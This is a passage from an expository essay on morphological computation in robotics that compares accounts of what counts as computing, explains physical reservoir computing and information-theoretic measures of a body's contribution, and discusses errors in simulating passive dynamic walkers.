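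Miłkowski replies to Putnam that in the "robot" example one state of the object does not cause the next. This is true, but it does not rule out Chalmers's clock, in which each state does cause the next. The mechanistic account has to exclude the clock through its idea of function, so the account is only as clear as that idea. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that medium independence is also a problem for the account. On one reading of the term, too many things compute, and on the other, the account cannot include supposed natural computations such as those of neurons.

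On the *semantic account*, computation is the processing of representations, which Jerry Fodor summed up as "no computation without representation". This definition includes minds and calculators and excludes most rocks. But people who paint a picture or record a speech also work with representations, and few would call that computing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has distinguished computing from other work with representations in a way that others accept. Critics add that the mathematical theory of computation does not seem to require representation.

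### If everything computes

Some scientists use the word "computation" more loosely. They say a natural system performs *intrinsic computation* when it stores or generates information in interesting ways, whether or not anyone uses it. Müller and Hoffmann note that this idea lacks a proper definition but find it useful for identifying systems that people might turn into computers.

*Pancomputationalism* is the view that every physical system computes. In its unlimited form, a system such as Putnam's rock performs every computation. In its limited form, which Chalmers accepts, each system performs only one or a few computations, depending on how its states cause one another. The limited form still lets us distinguish a leg from a chip, since they would perform different computations, but we could no longer explain what is special about either by saying that it computes. It is also hard to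 say which computation a system performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a galaxy, which we can model using cells and time steps of different sizes. Each choice gives a different computation, and the galaxy would apparently have to perform them all.

Some physicists go further and suggest that the universe itself is a computer, perhaps a vast grid of cells that change by fixed rules. There is little evidence for this. The idea also wouldn't help roboticists much, because a stiff leg would be as much a part of the computer as a springy one.

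Müller and Hoffmann think that talk of offloading depends on pancomputationalism. If everything that happens when a robot walks is computation, then the body must perform whatever computation the controller does not. But if some of what happens is not computation, then what remains after subtracting the controller's share may be only physics. They see the same assumption in a remark by Füchslin and colleagues that "control implies computation". As a counterexample, they mention the centrifugal governor, which controls a steam engine but which they do not regard as a computer.

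### Five test cases

The governor has two weights that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows down again. The table compares the governor with the passive walker, the fly's eye, Paul's XOR robot and a trained reservoir. In a trained reservoir, a trained readout combines the responses of a physical system, such as a network of springs, into an output. The table leaves out pancomputationalism, according to which all five compute.

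| Case | Horsman and colleagues | Mechanistic account | Semantic account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive walker | No, because nobody encodes or decodes anything | No, because its parts and its weight matter as such | No, because nothing in it represents anything |
| Governor | No, unless someone uses it to solve a problem | Unclear | Only if the position of the weights represents speed |
| Fly's eye | No, because it starts from light and not from an abstract problem | Yes, as part of a larger mechanism | Yes, if its signals represent motion |
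| XOR robot | Only when someone uses it to work out XOR | Yes | Only if its inputs and movement stand for truth values |
| Trained reservoir | Yes, within the range that people have tested | Yes | Yes, if its inputs and outputs represent something |

The walker is the easiest case. Müller and Hoffmann call it "pure physics walking" and say it doesn't compute, because nobody built it to predict the result of an abstract calculation. Miłkowski agrees, but his reason is that the walker depends on its physical medium and would stop working properly without the Earth's gravity. The example is not ideal, since in McGeer's equations weaker gravity slows the steps without changing their pattern. But the walker does need weight, which no voltage or light signal could replace.

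The governor is harder for the mechanistic account. The position of its weights carries information about the engine's speed to the valve, and an engineer could use a sensor and a wire instead, so the governor looks rather like Miłkowski's thermostat. Saying that the governor's function is to regulate an engine and not to process information wouldn't distinguish the two, because a thermostat's function is to regulate a boiler.

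Müller and Hoffmann disagree with Miłkowski about whether the fly's eye computes. Müller and Hoffmann allow that evolution could be said to have designed the eye to carry out its transformation, but they deny that it computes in the strict sense, because the fly does not start with an abstract problem and encode it in the eye. Miłkowski finds this requirement poorly motivated, since a problem can be both abstract and concrete. When Turing built machinery to break the Enigma cipher, he was solving a mathematical problem and also helping to defeat Hitler.

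Miłkowski is right that something can serve a practical purpose and still be a computation. Still, Horsman and colleagues require encoding as well as decoding. The fly's brain may decode the eye's signals, but nothing in the fly encodes a problem in the eye. On Horsman and colleagues' account, the eye is more like a measuring instrument with a correction built into its scale. As with the cricket's ear, the dispute is partly about what to call computation.

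The reservoir comes closest to an ordinary computer, since people feed it an input and read off an answer. Müller and Hoffmann count it as computation, with the reservation that nobody designed bodies for this purpose. Horsman and colleagues discuss a liquid crystal display that a search program had configured to compute, although nobody had a physical theory of how it did so. People could rely on it for the kinds of input they had tested, but had no basis for trusting it on other kinds. A reservoir whose readout has only been fitted to examples is in much the same position.

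Müller and Hoffmann sort such cases into three classes. In the first, which includes walkers, gecko feet and the coffee gripper, morphology facilitates control. In the second, which includes the fly's eye and a rat's whiskers, it facilitates perception. Only the third class, reservoirs such as networks of springs or a silicone octopus arm, performs morphological computation proper. Müller and Hoffmann add that supporters of embodiment have their own reason to avoid the word "computation" for the walkers and geckos, because it suggests that an ordinary computer could do the same job, while these supporters usually want to say that the body is indispensable.

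### Whether a body computes on its own

Nowakowski (2017), in *Bodily Processing*, argues that parts of the body can compute, but only together with some central system, however simple. The passive walker doesn't compute because it has no such system, while the fly's eye does because the fly's brain uses the results. Nowakowski sees no reason why a brain could not be the user of a body. He also counts the XOR robot as a case of computation, but doubts that we can learn much from it about the bodies of more complex animals.

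This seems a sensible way to treat the eye, but it doesn't distinguish bodies from ordinary computer parts, since a memory chip also does nothing useful without the rest of the machine. Nowakowski's point about reservoirs is more important for theories of embodied cognition. The same body can serve for different computations, depending on the readout attached to it, and any sufficiently complex body will do. So the particular body matters rather little in the clearest case of a computing body, whereas these theories need particular kinds of body to make a difference.

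Zahedi and Ay defend calling the walker a case of morphological computation. They grant that a purely mechanical system does not calculate in the usual sense, but say that people built the walker to simulate the morphological computation in human walking. This argument assumes that the swing of a human leg is computation, which is the point in dispute. It also doesn't fit McGeer's machine very well, since his interest was practical. However, Zahedi and Ay set out to measure the contribution of the body and its surroundings, and the walker's body contributes to its walking whether or not we call this computation.

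The dispute continued in 2025, when Alexandre Pitti and colleagues published an article on "informational embodiment" in *Physics of Life Reviews*. They applied information theory, the mathematics of coding and transmitting messages, to perception, movement and body design. Hoffmann (2025) replied in a published comment, *The body is not there to compute*, that animals evolved nervous systems to compute and bodies to survive by acting robustly without wasting energy. He described the XOR robot and the reservoirs as demonstrations rather than practical technology. He recalled that the researcher Inman Harvey once told Rolf Pfeifer after a talk that he agreed with everything in it but would call the subject "morphological non-computation".

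A body's main purpose doesn't settle whether parts of it compute, and Hoffmann himself says that the placement of animals' receptors evolved to preprocess information. His argument is stronger for movement. Pitti and colleagues favour designs that maximise entropy, making every signal as informative as possible and so removing redundancy. Hoffmann replies that redundancy makes animals versatile. An arm with more joints than it needs can still reach a cup when something blocks the usual path, and an animal without such spare capacity would cope badly with surprises. He suggests testing their approach on the passive walker, and asks whether information theory could explain how it works or help anyone design one. McGeer had already explained its gait and stability with equations of motion.

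## Soft bodies used as computers, and measures of what a body contributes

The trained reservoir is the test case closest to an ordinary computer, and it has the most developed mathematics of anything roboticists call morphological computation.

### How a reservoir works

Reservoir computing began in the early 2000s as a quick way to train recurrent neural networks. The connections in these networks form loops, so the network's state depends on earlier inputs as well as the latest one. The standard training method adjusts every connection, which is slow and doesn't always find good values. In reservoir computing, engineers usually leave the connections alone and train only a *readout*, which combines the activity of the network's units into an output. The network is called the *reservoir*. *Physical reservoir computing* (Nakajima, 2020) points out that the reservoir doesn't have to be a neural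 network, since other systems that respond to inputs in a rich and repeatable way can do the same job. Physical reservoir computing uses a material system, such as a laser, a bucket of water or a soft robot arm.

Let $u(t)$ be the input at time step $t$, and let $x(t)$ be the list of numbers $x_1(t), \ldots, x_n(t)$ that describes the reservoir's state. With a linear readout, the whole device follows two equations:

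$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), \qquad y(t) = w_1x_1(t) + \cdots + w_nx_n(t).$$

The physics of the reservoir fixes $f$, and training changes only the weights $w_1, \ldots, w_n$. The engineer feeds in a known input, records the states, and calculates the weights that bring $y$ closest to the desired output. This is linear regression, the method people use to fit a straight line to points, so a single calculation finds the best weights. Several readouts can share one reservoir and do different tasks at the same time, because training one doesn't affect the others.

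The reservoir has to respond in the same way whenever it receives the same input, however it was moving beforehand. Nakajima calls this the echo state property. When it holds, the state depends only on past inputs:

$$x(t) = \phi(u(t-1), u(t-2), \ldots).$$

The function $\phi$ is what the reservoir contributes. For example, suppose one part of a reservoir keeps half of its old value at each step and adds the new input, while another part keeps a fifth. After a while their values are

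$$x_1(t) = u(t-1) + 0.5\,u(t-2) + 0.25\,u(t-3) + \cdots$$
$$x_2(t) = u(t-1) + 0.2\,u(t-2) + 0.04\,u(t-3) + \cdots$$

A readout with weights of 1 and −1 gives $0.3\,u(t-2) + 0.21\,u(t-3) + \cdots$, which depends on earlier inputs but not the latest one. The readout has no memory, so all the memory comes from the reservoir. If both parts kept half of their old value, the same readout would always give zero, so a useful reservoir needs parts that differ from one another.

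This small reservoir can only add up past inputs. It cannot multiply them or compute XOR, for the same reason that a single perceptron can't. If the readout is linear, the reservoir has to supply the nonlinearity as well as the memory.

Water can supply both. Thomas Natschläger, Wolfgang Maass and Henry Markram imagined a computer made from a cup of coffee. Someone stirs the coffee or drops in sugar cubes, and a camera films the surface. If the ripples left by two cubes differ from those left by one, a readout with no memory can report how many cubes fell in during the last two seconds. Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka then tried the idea with a real bucket of water. According to Nakajima, it could perform XOR and speech recognition tasks.

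### What Hauser and colleagues proved

Hauser and colleagues asked which computations a springy body could do as a reservoir. They considered *filters*, which turn one continuous signal into another, as a robot has to turn signals from its sensors into motor commands. Their theorem covers filters with two properties. The filter must be time-invariant, which means that delaying the input only delays the output. It must also have fading memory, so that the distant past makes hardly any difference. In mathematical terms, a filter $F$ has fading memory if, for every input $u$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there are a $\delta > 0$ and a length of time $T$ such that

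$$|(Fv)(0) - (Fu)(0)| < \varepsilon$$

for every input $v$ that stayed within $\delta$ of $u$ from time $-T$ to time 0. A running average of the last minute's wind speed has fading memory. A light switch doesn't, because whether the light is on now may depend on what someone did last week.

The theorem applies a result that Boyd and Chua published in 1985. It says that a device with two stages can approximate any such filter as closely as one likes:

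1. The first stage is a set of simpler filters that all receive the same input. They too must be time-invariant and have fading memory. They must also come from a varied enough collection that, whenever two inputs have differed at some time in the past, at least one filter in the collection gives a different output now.
2. The second stage is a readout without memory that can approximate any continuous function of the first stage's outputs.

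Hauser and colleagues showed that masses on springs can form the first stage. A mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$ and damping $d$, pushed by a force $u$, obeys

$$m\ddot{x} = -kx - d\dot{x} + u.$$

After a knock, its motion changes at rates given by

$$s = -\frac{d}{2m} \pm \sqrt{\left(\frac{d}{2m}\right)^2 - \frac{k}{m}}.$$

Both values have a negative real part whenever the mass, stiffness and damping are positive, so the effect of the knock dies away exponentially and the spring has fading memory. A collection of different springs also meets the variety condition.

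The springs in this proof are linear, so the readout must be nonlinear. With a linear readout, the system could only compute weighted sums of past inputs. Hauser and colleagues used a small neural network as the readout, so the springs supply the memory and the network supplies the nonlinearity. They also claim that a linear readout is enough if the body is a complex network of nonlinear springs. This claim rests on simulations and an informal argument. A linear readout that receives the inputs and all their products can compute any quadratic function as a weighted sum. A complex nonlinear body mixes its inputs in so many ways that it should provide something similar to these products.

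The theorem also doesn't specify how many springs a particular task needs or which springs would work well, except that they should differ from one another.

### The simulated springs

Hauser and colleagues first simulated ten separate linear springs with random stiffness and damping. The task was to produce

$$y(t) = \iint h(\tau_1,\tau_2)\,u(t-\tau_1)\,u(t-\tau_2)\,d\tau_1 d\tau_2,$$

where $h$ gives the most weight to inputs from about a tenth of a second earlier. This requires memory, because the inputs are in the past, and nonlinearity, because the formula multiplies them. With a neural network as the readout, the mean squared error was 0.0068. When all ten springs were identical, the error was 0.96, about 140 times as large. A second network reading the same ten springs learned to imitate a damped pendulum.

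They then simulated a flat network of 30 masses joined by 78 nonlinear springs, with a linear readout that added up the springs' lengths. The input was the path of a robot arm's tip as it traced a figure of eight, and the output was the turning force needed at each of the arm's two joints. They generated 400 such networks at random, and even the worst had an error below 0.001. Giving the best network identical springs made its error 7,600 times as large. The best network also imitated three other filters at once, with a separate readout for each. One of these filters depended on inputs and outputs up to ten time steps back, which is usually hard for recurrent networks to learn.

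These results support the claim about linear readouts, but the tests were rather easy. In the arm task, the network learned only one path at one speed. For the three filters, the test signal was the next five seconds of the training signal. The comparison without a body was also undemanding, because the remaining readout received only the present input and was bound to fail without memory. Hauser and colleagues mention that a tapped delay line, a device that stores recent inputs and passes them on, also satisfies the theorem's condition about variety. A fairly simple memory circuit could therefore replace the springs, provided that the readout was nonlinear.

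This makes reservoirs, like the fly's eye, a good example of offloading in the strict sense. The body supplies the function $\phi$, which a controller could calculate instead.

### Adding feedback

A body with fading memory eventually comes to rest when the input stops, so it cannot by itself sustain a rhythm such as walking or retain an instruction indefinitely. Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues (2012), in *The role of feedback in morphological computation with compliant bodies*, removed these limits by feeding signals from the body back into it as forces.

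Their example is the Van der Pol oscillator, which obeys

$$\ddot{x} = -x + (1 - x^2)\dot{x}.$$

The last term pushes the oscillator along when $x$ is small and slows it down when $x$ is large, so it settles into a steady rhythm. Now take a nonlinear spring with a mass of 1 on the end. Let $p(x)$ be its elastic force, $q(\dot{x})$ its friction and $v$ the force from outside, so that $\ddot{x} = -p(x) - q(\dot{x}) + v$. If the feedback is

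$$v = p(x) + q(\dot{x}) - x + (1 - x^2)\dot{x},$$

the spring moves exactly like the Van der Pol oscillator. The same method works for a very large class of systems, and combining several springs extends it to more complicated ones. Hauser and colleagues conclude that there is no longer any limit in principle on what such a body can compute, provided that the feedback and the readout can be any continuous functions.

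However, the first two terms of the feedback cancel the spring's elasticity and friction, and the others supply the forces of the oscillator. The body then contributes only its inertia, which turns force into changes of speed and speed into changes of position. Hauser and colleagues correctly say that the body takes over the "dynamic" part of the computation, but a plain mass without a spring would do this just as well. The feedback's designer also has to know the spring's exact properties to cancel them.

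In their simulations, Hauser and colleagues avoided this problem by using linear feedback with random weights and training only a linear readout. They had no theory to predict how well this would work. A network of 10 masses and 22 springs learned the Van der Pol rhythm. Another network learned a different rhythm and returned to it after ten seconds of strong, constant forces on all its masses. It could also start the rhythm from rest. A larger network, with 50 masses and 137 springs, produced the rhythms of four gaits (walk, trot, pace and bound), and they only had to change the readout's weights to switch between them. In another network, squeezing some of the masses with a steady force changed the rhythm.

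The gaits in these simulations were four output signals that could have driven four legs, but no animal or robot walked. The networks lay in a plane without gravity. Hauser and colleagues infer that real bodies could do what the networks did, because the networks simulate real physical systems. This is plausible for a body that closely resembles the model, but it needed testing on an actual soft body.

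### The octopus arm

The best-known test used an arm modelled on an octopus's. An octopus arm has no bones, and its muscles keep the same volume as they move, so squeezing one part makes another bulge or lengthen. Nakajima and his colleagues first simulated such an arm with biologically plausible settings and found it could serve as a reservoir for complex nonlinear computations. They then used a real silicone arm, with ten internal sensors that measured its bending every 0.03 seconds. The sequence of motor commands was the input, and the ten readings were the state of the reservoir.

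A soft arm bends in more ways than its motors can directly control, and it keeps moving for a while after each command. These features give it the variety and memory that a reservoir needs. According to Nakajima, the arm computed well "in some conditions". It retains information about a command only while the resulting movement lasts, and its ten sensors measure only part of the silicone's motion.

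Nakajima's group also fed the output back as the next motor command, so that the arm's present shape helped determine its next movement. Nakajima concludes that the controller and the thing it controls are the same in this scheme. That seems an exaggeration, because although the arm supplied the memory and nonlinearity, something still had to read the sensors, apply the weights and drive the motors. Kitty, a four-legged robot, controlled its gait in a similar way through its soft spine. *Moving a Robot Arm by Exploiting its Complex Compliant Morphology*, by Hauser and Griesbacher, applies the idea to a simulated robot arm.

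Nakajima argues that once someone knows the function $\phi$, an ordinary computer can carry it out, so a physical system such as a silicone body has to offer some advantage besides processing information. For instance, a laser is extremely fast, some magnetic devices survive radiation that would destroy ordinary electronics, and a robot's body is already there to be used.

Nakajima's survey lists reservoirs made from optical and magnetic devices, quantum systems, analogue circuits, fluids and cultured neurons. Most of these devices are attractive for their speed or low energy use, which have little to do with bodies. The idea has spread much less in robotics, where Hoffmann regards reservoirs as demonstrations. In *System 0/1/2/3*, Taniguchi, Hirai and colleagues (2025) complained that robotics foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that many researchers now train to control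 robots, concentrate on processing data and neglect the physical interaction between body and surroundings. In *Softness is Something You also Need! Why Compliance Helps Control*, Bonsignorio, Barletta and colleagues (November 2026) wrote that most robots, including soft ones, still have top-down control and a clear separation between mind and body.

### Measuring the body's contribution in bits

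Treating a body as a reservoir shows what it can compute when someone attaches a readout to it, but not how much it contributes when an animal or robot simply walks. Zahedi and Ay used information theory to measure that contribution.

They divide everything into a controller and a *world*, which includes both the body and its surroundings. Let $W$ be the state of the world now, $A$ the controller's present command, and $W'$ the state of the world one step later. If the command alone determined what happened next, the body and surroundings would contribute nothing. Zahedi and Ay therefore measure how much better one can predict $W'$ from $W$ and $A$ together than from $A$ alone. This quantity is the *conditional mutual information*:

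$$I(W';W|A) = H(W'|A) - H(W'|W,A).$$

Here $H(W'|A)$ is the average uncertainty about the next state, in bits, when we know only the command, and $H(W'|W,A)$ is the average uncertainty when we also know the present state. Each is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over everything that can happen, where $p$ is the probability of the next state given what we know.

For example, suppose that a leg is always either forward or back. Half the time, at random, the motor is off and the leg swings to the other side. Otherwise the motor pushes the leg forward or pulls it back, with equal chances, wherever it was before. When the motor is off, the command leaves the next position completely open, and knowing the present position settles it. This is worth 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. When the motor is on, the command already settles the next position,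 so the present position adds 0 bits. The average is

$$I(W';W|A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = 0.5 \text{ bits}.$$

Zahedi and Ay also propose an alternative measure that starts from the opposite assumption, that the world contributes everything, and then subtracts the influence of the command, $I(W';A|W)$. They scale both measures to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't change the values here because the leg's position holds at most 1 bit. The two measures give different results for some variations on the leg.

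| How the leg moves | Influence of the world | 1 minus influence of the command |
|---|---|---|
| Motor always off, leg swings to the other side | 1 | 1 |
| Motor always sets the position | 0 | 0 |
| Motor on half the time | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Leg moves at random, whatever the command | 0 | 1 |
| One command reverses the leg, the other leaves it where it is | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the next position is the XOR of the present position and the command. Neither predicts the next position alone, but together they determine it. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, call this synergistic information and argue that it shouldn't be attributed entirely to the body. They divide $I(W';W|A)$ into synergistic information and the information that only $W$ provides, and propose the second part, which is 0 for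 the XOR leg, as a better measure of morphological computation.

$I(W';W|A)$ can also understate the body's contribution in any robot that senses its own movements. Suppose that the leg always swings to the other side by itself, while the controller senses its position and sends a matching command to an unplugged motor. The command has no effect, but it reveals where the leg is, so the present position adds no information about the next one. The measure is therefore 0, even though the body produces all the movement. In Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh's toy model, the measure likewise falls towards zero as the command depends more closely on what the robot senses. A low score may therefore reflect only how closely the commands follow the sensor readings. Zahedi and Ay also propose some causal measures, which try to separate a command's effects from mere correlations.

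The measure also doesn't separate the body from its surroundings, so a passive walker's high score reflects the legs, the ramp and gravity together. Because the walker receives no commands, the formula reduces to how well its present state predicts its next one. The same would be true of a rock rolling down a hill, or of a dead trout, which Nakajima mentions can make lifelike swimming movements when placed among swirling currents. So the measure quantifies how much the physical world shapes what happens next, but it doesn't show whether any of this is computation. It is also distinct from integrated information, which one theory of consciousness relies on.

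### Muscles and motors

Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping*, applied the measure to a more realistic movement. They simulated a hopping person as a single weight that moves up and down. Gravity acts on it all the time, and a leg pushes it upwards whenever it is less than a metre above the ground. They compared three kinds of leg:

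- A realistic muscle, whose force depends in a nonlinear way on its length and on how fast it is changing length. A simple reflex stimulates it more strongly when its force was greater 15 milliseconds earlier.
- A simplified muscle with the same kind of reflex, whose force ignores length and varies in proportion to speed.
- An electric motor that follows a recording of the realistic muscle's movement. Its controller corrects any error in position or speed.

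All three hopped to the same height, 7 centimetres above the point where the leg leaves the ground. The motor was too weak to lift an 80-kilogram person, so its hopper weighed only 0.68 kilograms. The world state was the weight's position, speed and acceleration, each divided into 300 possible values.

| | Realistic muscle | Simplified muscle | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(W';W\mid A)$, in bits | 7.219 | 4.975 | 4.960 |
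| Second measure, in bits | 7.310 | 5.153 | 4.990 |

The second measure is $I(W';W) - I(A;S)$, where $S$ is what the controller senses. It is higher when movement is varied but predictable, and lower when the controller is more complex. Including the controller's complexity is a change of approach, because Zahedi and Ay had argued that it is a poor guide to what the body contributes.

On both measures, the realistic muscle scored about 2 bits higher than the other legs. The simplified muscle and the motor differed by only 0.015 bits on the first measure, which means little. In a system without randomness, such as these models, the second measure can't exceed the first, but it does for all three legs, by up to 0.18 bits. Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues explain that dividing the data into 300 values introduces some artificial randomness. An error of that size is more than ten times the difference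 between the simplified muscle and the motor, but far smaller than the realistic muscle's lead.

The muscle's extra contribution comes mostly from the difference between its commands and the motor's. The motor copied the realistic muscle's path, so the two weights moved in almost the same way. Because nothing in the models is random, the measure equals the uncertainty about the next state that remains once we know the command. This uncertainty is lower for the motor, since the next state is easier to predict from the motor's voltage than from the signal sent to the muscle. This fits the idea that a muscle needs less detailed instructions. It also agrees with an earlier study by Haeufle and others, cited in the paper, which found that hopping with muscles takes about a twentieth as much control information as hopping with a motor.

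Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues also calculated the score at each moment of the hop. In the air, the three legs scored the same, because gravity alone determines the movement. On landing, all three scores dropped. The realistic muscle's score then rose again and peaked about halfway through its time on the ground, when the muscle was most compressed. These moment-by-moment scores are more informative than the averages, which include the time in the air, when the legs have nothing to push against.

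### A walker with a compliant ankle

In 2026, Bonsignorio and colleagues asked why a compliant joint might make the passive walker easier to control. They described the walker by its *phase space*, the set of all combinations of angle and speed it could have. They argue that a smaller or more orderly range of possible states should leave less for a controller to do.

Their simplest walker has all its mass at the hip. When a foot lands, the walker keeps a fraction $\cos 2\alpha$ of its turning speed, which is McGeer's formula for the rimless wheel with $r = 0$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, this fraction is 0.825, so the walker loses about 32 per cent of its kinetic energy at each step. For a rigid walker with heavier legs, they sampled states at random and kept those that were still suitable for walking after a foot landed. The volume of suitable states rose from 0.056 on a slope of half a degree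 to 0.159 on a slope of four degrees.

They then gave the leg a springy ankle. One might expect this to rule out some of the leg's movements, but it doesn't. The ankle can always be at rest and use no energy, so the leg can still have every combination of angle and speed that it had before. What changes is how often each combination occurs. If we choose states at random from all those with energy up to $E$, and the energy depends on the squares of $d$ variables, the average energy is

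$$\frac{d}{d+2}\,E.$$

A rigid leg has two variables, angle and speed, so its average energy is $E/2$. Adding the ankle makes four variables and raises the average to $2E/3$, but half of that is in the ankle, so the leg's average falls to $E/3$. More of the leg's possible states are therefore near rest. Bonsignorio and colleagues measured how varied these states were by comparing 300 sampled states with one another, and repeated this 20 times. The average score was 11.935 for the rigid leg and 9.865 for the compliant one, a drop of about 17 per cent.

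This is weak evidence that soft ankles help control. The calculation behind these scores adds the energies of leg and ankle, so the ankle exerts no force on the leg. The ankle's stiffness doesn't affect the result, and a weight on a spring that merely travelled along with the leg would lower the score by the same amount. The paper's theory concerns how often a walking machine visits each state, but the samples come from all the states that the energy allows, not from a walker taking steps. Bonsignorio and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't directly measure a controller's memory, computing time or energy use. They present the link between the score and the controller's work as a hypothesis, and the study includes no controller that could test it.

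### The same measures in a simulator

Most of this evidence comes from simulated bodies, although the silicone arm, Kitty and the bucket of water were physical. The spring networks in both papers by Hauser and colleagues were computer simulations, as were the hopping legs. The compliant ankle was a set of equations with randomly sampled states, and the toy models used to test the information measures represented bodies with only a few probabilities.

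These measures apply to a simulated body just as they do to a physical one, so the studies can be run in simulation. The formula for $I(W';W|A)$ contains only the probabilities of states and commands. Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues explain it using a robot simulation, where $W$ is the state of the simulator, including the positions and speeds of all the objects and the forces on them, and $A$ is the value that the controller passes to the physics engine. If a simulated leg and a real one go through the same states with the same probabilities, they get the same score. Similarly, a simulated arm used as a reservoir gives the readout the same signals as a real arm with the same $\phi$.

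So if bodies matter to consciousness because of what these measures capture, accurately simulated bodies matter in the same way. Anyone who thinks a simulated body lacks something important needs a different reason, because whatever is missing doesn't affect the score.

The score depends on where we draw the line between controller and world. In a robot, we can usually use the wiring as a guide. In a simulator, one processor may calculate both sides, and a programmer can move the line without changing how the body moves. For example, the physics engine could calculate the pull of a spring in a leg, which would make the spring part of the world. The control program could instead calculate the pull and send it to a simulated motor as a command. The leg would move identically and the processor would do much the same arithmetic, but the body's measured contribution could be quite different.

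## What is lost when a body's physics is simulated: accuracy, computability and cost

The information measures apply to a simulated body as they do to a real one only if the simulation is accurate. Hoffmann and Müller write that a "reality gap" always remains between simulated and real physics, and people often make the stronger claim that a body can't be simulated without loss. This may mean that the simulator's numbers are wrong, that no program could calculate the right ones, or that calculating them takes too much time or energy. It may also mean that simulators leave out physical detail that matters, or that a simulated body is the wrong kind of thing, however good its numbers are. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. Inaccuracy is the easiest to study, because it appears even in simulations of a machine with two straight legs.

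### The simplest walking model

In 1998 Mariano Garcia and his colleagues reduced McGeer's walker to two rigid legs with a frictionless hinge at the hip. All the mass is at the hip, except for feet so light that their swing has no effect on it. The only thing left to vary is the slope of the ramp. Obayashi, Aoi and colleagues (2014), in *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking*, set out the equations. Let $\theta$ be the angle of the standing leg from a line perpendicular to the ramp, positive when the leg leans uphill. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the legs and $\gamma$ the slope. The unit of time is $\sqrt{l/g}$, which is about 0.32 seconds for a leg one metre long. While one foot is in the air,

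$$\ddot\theta = \sin(\theta-\gamma), \qquad \ddot\varphi = \sin(\theta-\gamma) + \dot\theta^2\sin\varphi - \cos(\theta-\gamma)\sin\varphi.$$

The first equation describes an upside-down pendulum, which falls away from the vertical. The second describes an ordinary pendulum that hangs from a moving hip. The swinging foot lands when $\varphi = 2\theta$ and the standing leg leans downhill. (The model ignores the scuffing that McGeer's motors prevented.) At landing the legs swap roles and the four numbers jump:

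$$\theta \to -\theta, \quad \dot\theta \to \dot\theta\cos2\theta, \quad \varphi \to -2\theta, \quad \dot\varphi \to \dot\theta\cos2\theta\,(1-\cos2\theta).$$

The factor $\cos 2\theta$ is the one from McGeer's rimless wheel, with all the mass at the hub.

A simulator steps the first pair of equations forward until the foot lands, applies the jump, and starts again. Kurz and Stergiou (2007), in *Do horizontal propulsive forces influence the nonlinear structure of locomotion?*, did this with a standard program that chooses its own time steps. Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, explain how such programs work. At each step the program makes two estimates of the next state, one more accurate than the other, and treats the difference between them, $e$, as the error. If $e$ is larger than the permitted error $\varepsilon$, the program tries again with a step of

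$$\Delta t_{\text{new}} = \Delta t\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{e}\right)^{1/5}.$$

An error 32 times too large therefore halves the step. Kurz and Stergiou set the permitted error at $10^{-11}$.

On slopes of up to about 0.015 radians, or 0.86 degrees, the model can settle into a gait in which every step is the same. At 0.016 it limps, alternating between two different steps. At 0.0178 it repeats a pattern of four steps. Between about 0.0184 and 0.019 the steps never repeat, and the gait is *chaotic*, meaning that fixed rules determine every step but tiny differences between two walkers grow until their steps no longer match. Above about 0.019, less than a quarter of a degree steeper than the limit for identical steps, the model has no lasting gait and falls.

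### Errors that die away and errors that grow

Time steps cause errors because a simulator only approximates the motion between one moment and the next. Suppose the standing leg is close to upright and falling, so that its distance from balance grows as $e^t$. In one unit of time, the true distance grows by a factor of 2.718. The simplest method multiplies the distance by $1+\Delta t$ at each step, which gives a factor of 2.594 with ten steps and 2.705 with a hundred. Adding steps can make the error arbitrarily small, and better methods need fewer steps for the same accuracy.

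The same growth magnifies any error already present. *Revisiting the stability of 2D passive biped walking* (Norris, Marsh and colleagues, 2008) studied a version of the model with heavier feet and found that some small errors grow throughout the swing. The gait can still be stable, because landing removes part of the error. In Garcia's model, the state just after landing depends only on the standing leg's angle and speed just before it, so an error in the swinging leg's speed disappears. On gentle slopes, errors shrink more at landing than they grow during the swing.

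For a simulated walker, a rounding error has the same effect as a slight nudge. The passive stability that helps the real machine recover from a bump therefore also damps rounding errors, and a regular gait can be as accurate after a thousand steps as after ten. However, Obayashi and colleagues found that the starting states that lead to steady walking form a thin V-shaped region with slits in it. Near an edge of this region, a tiny error can determine whether the walker walks or falls.

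On the chaotic slopes, errors grow on average. If they grow as $e^{\lambda t}$, an error of a nanometre reaches a millimetre, a million times its size, after

$$t = \frac{\ln 10^6}{\lambda} \approx \frac{13.8}{\lambda}.$$

If errors double at every step, $\lambda$ is 0.69 per step and the nanometre error grows to a millimetre in 20 steps. Starting with an error a thousand times smaller delays this by only ten steps. Kurz and Stergiou simulated 3,000 steps for each gait they analysed. If errors doubled at each of those steps, an error of $10^{-11}$ radians would reach a thousandth of a radian within 27 steps, so the positions of the simulated legs would differ from the exact solution for almost the whole run.

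### Does the exact path matter?

A real walker wouldn't follow the exact solution either. *Predicting the mean first passage time (MFPT) to reach any state* describes experiments with a real eight-spoked rimless wheel, in which the speed lost at impact varied between impacts. Two runs of such a wheel will differ even if it is released in the same way, so it seems unreasonable to require a simulation to match one particular run. A fairer test is whether simulated runs differ from real ones by more than real runs differ from one another.

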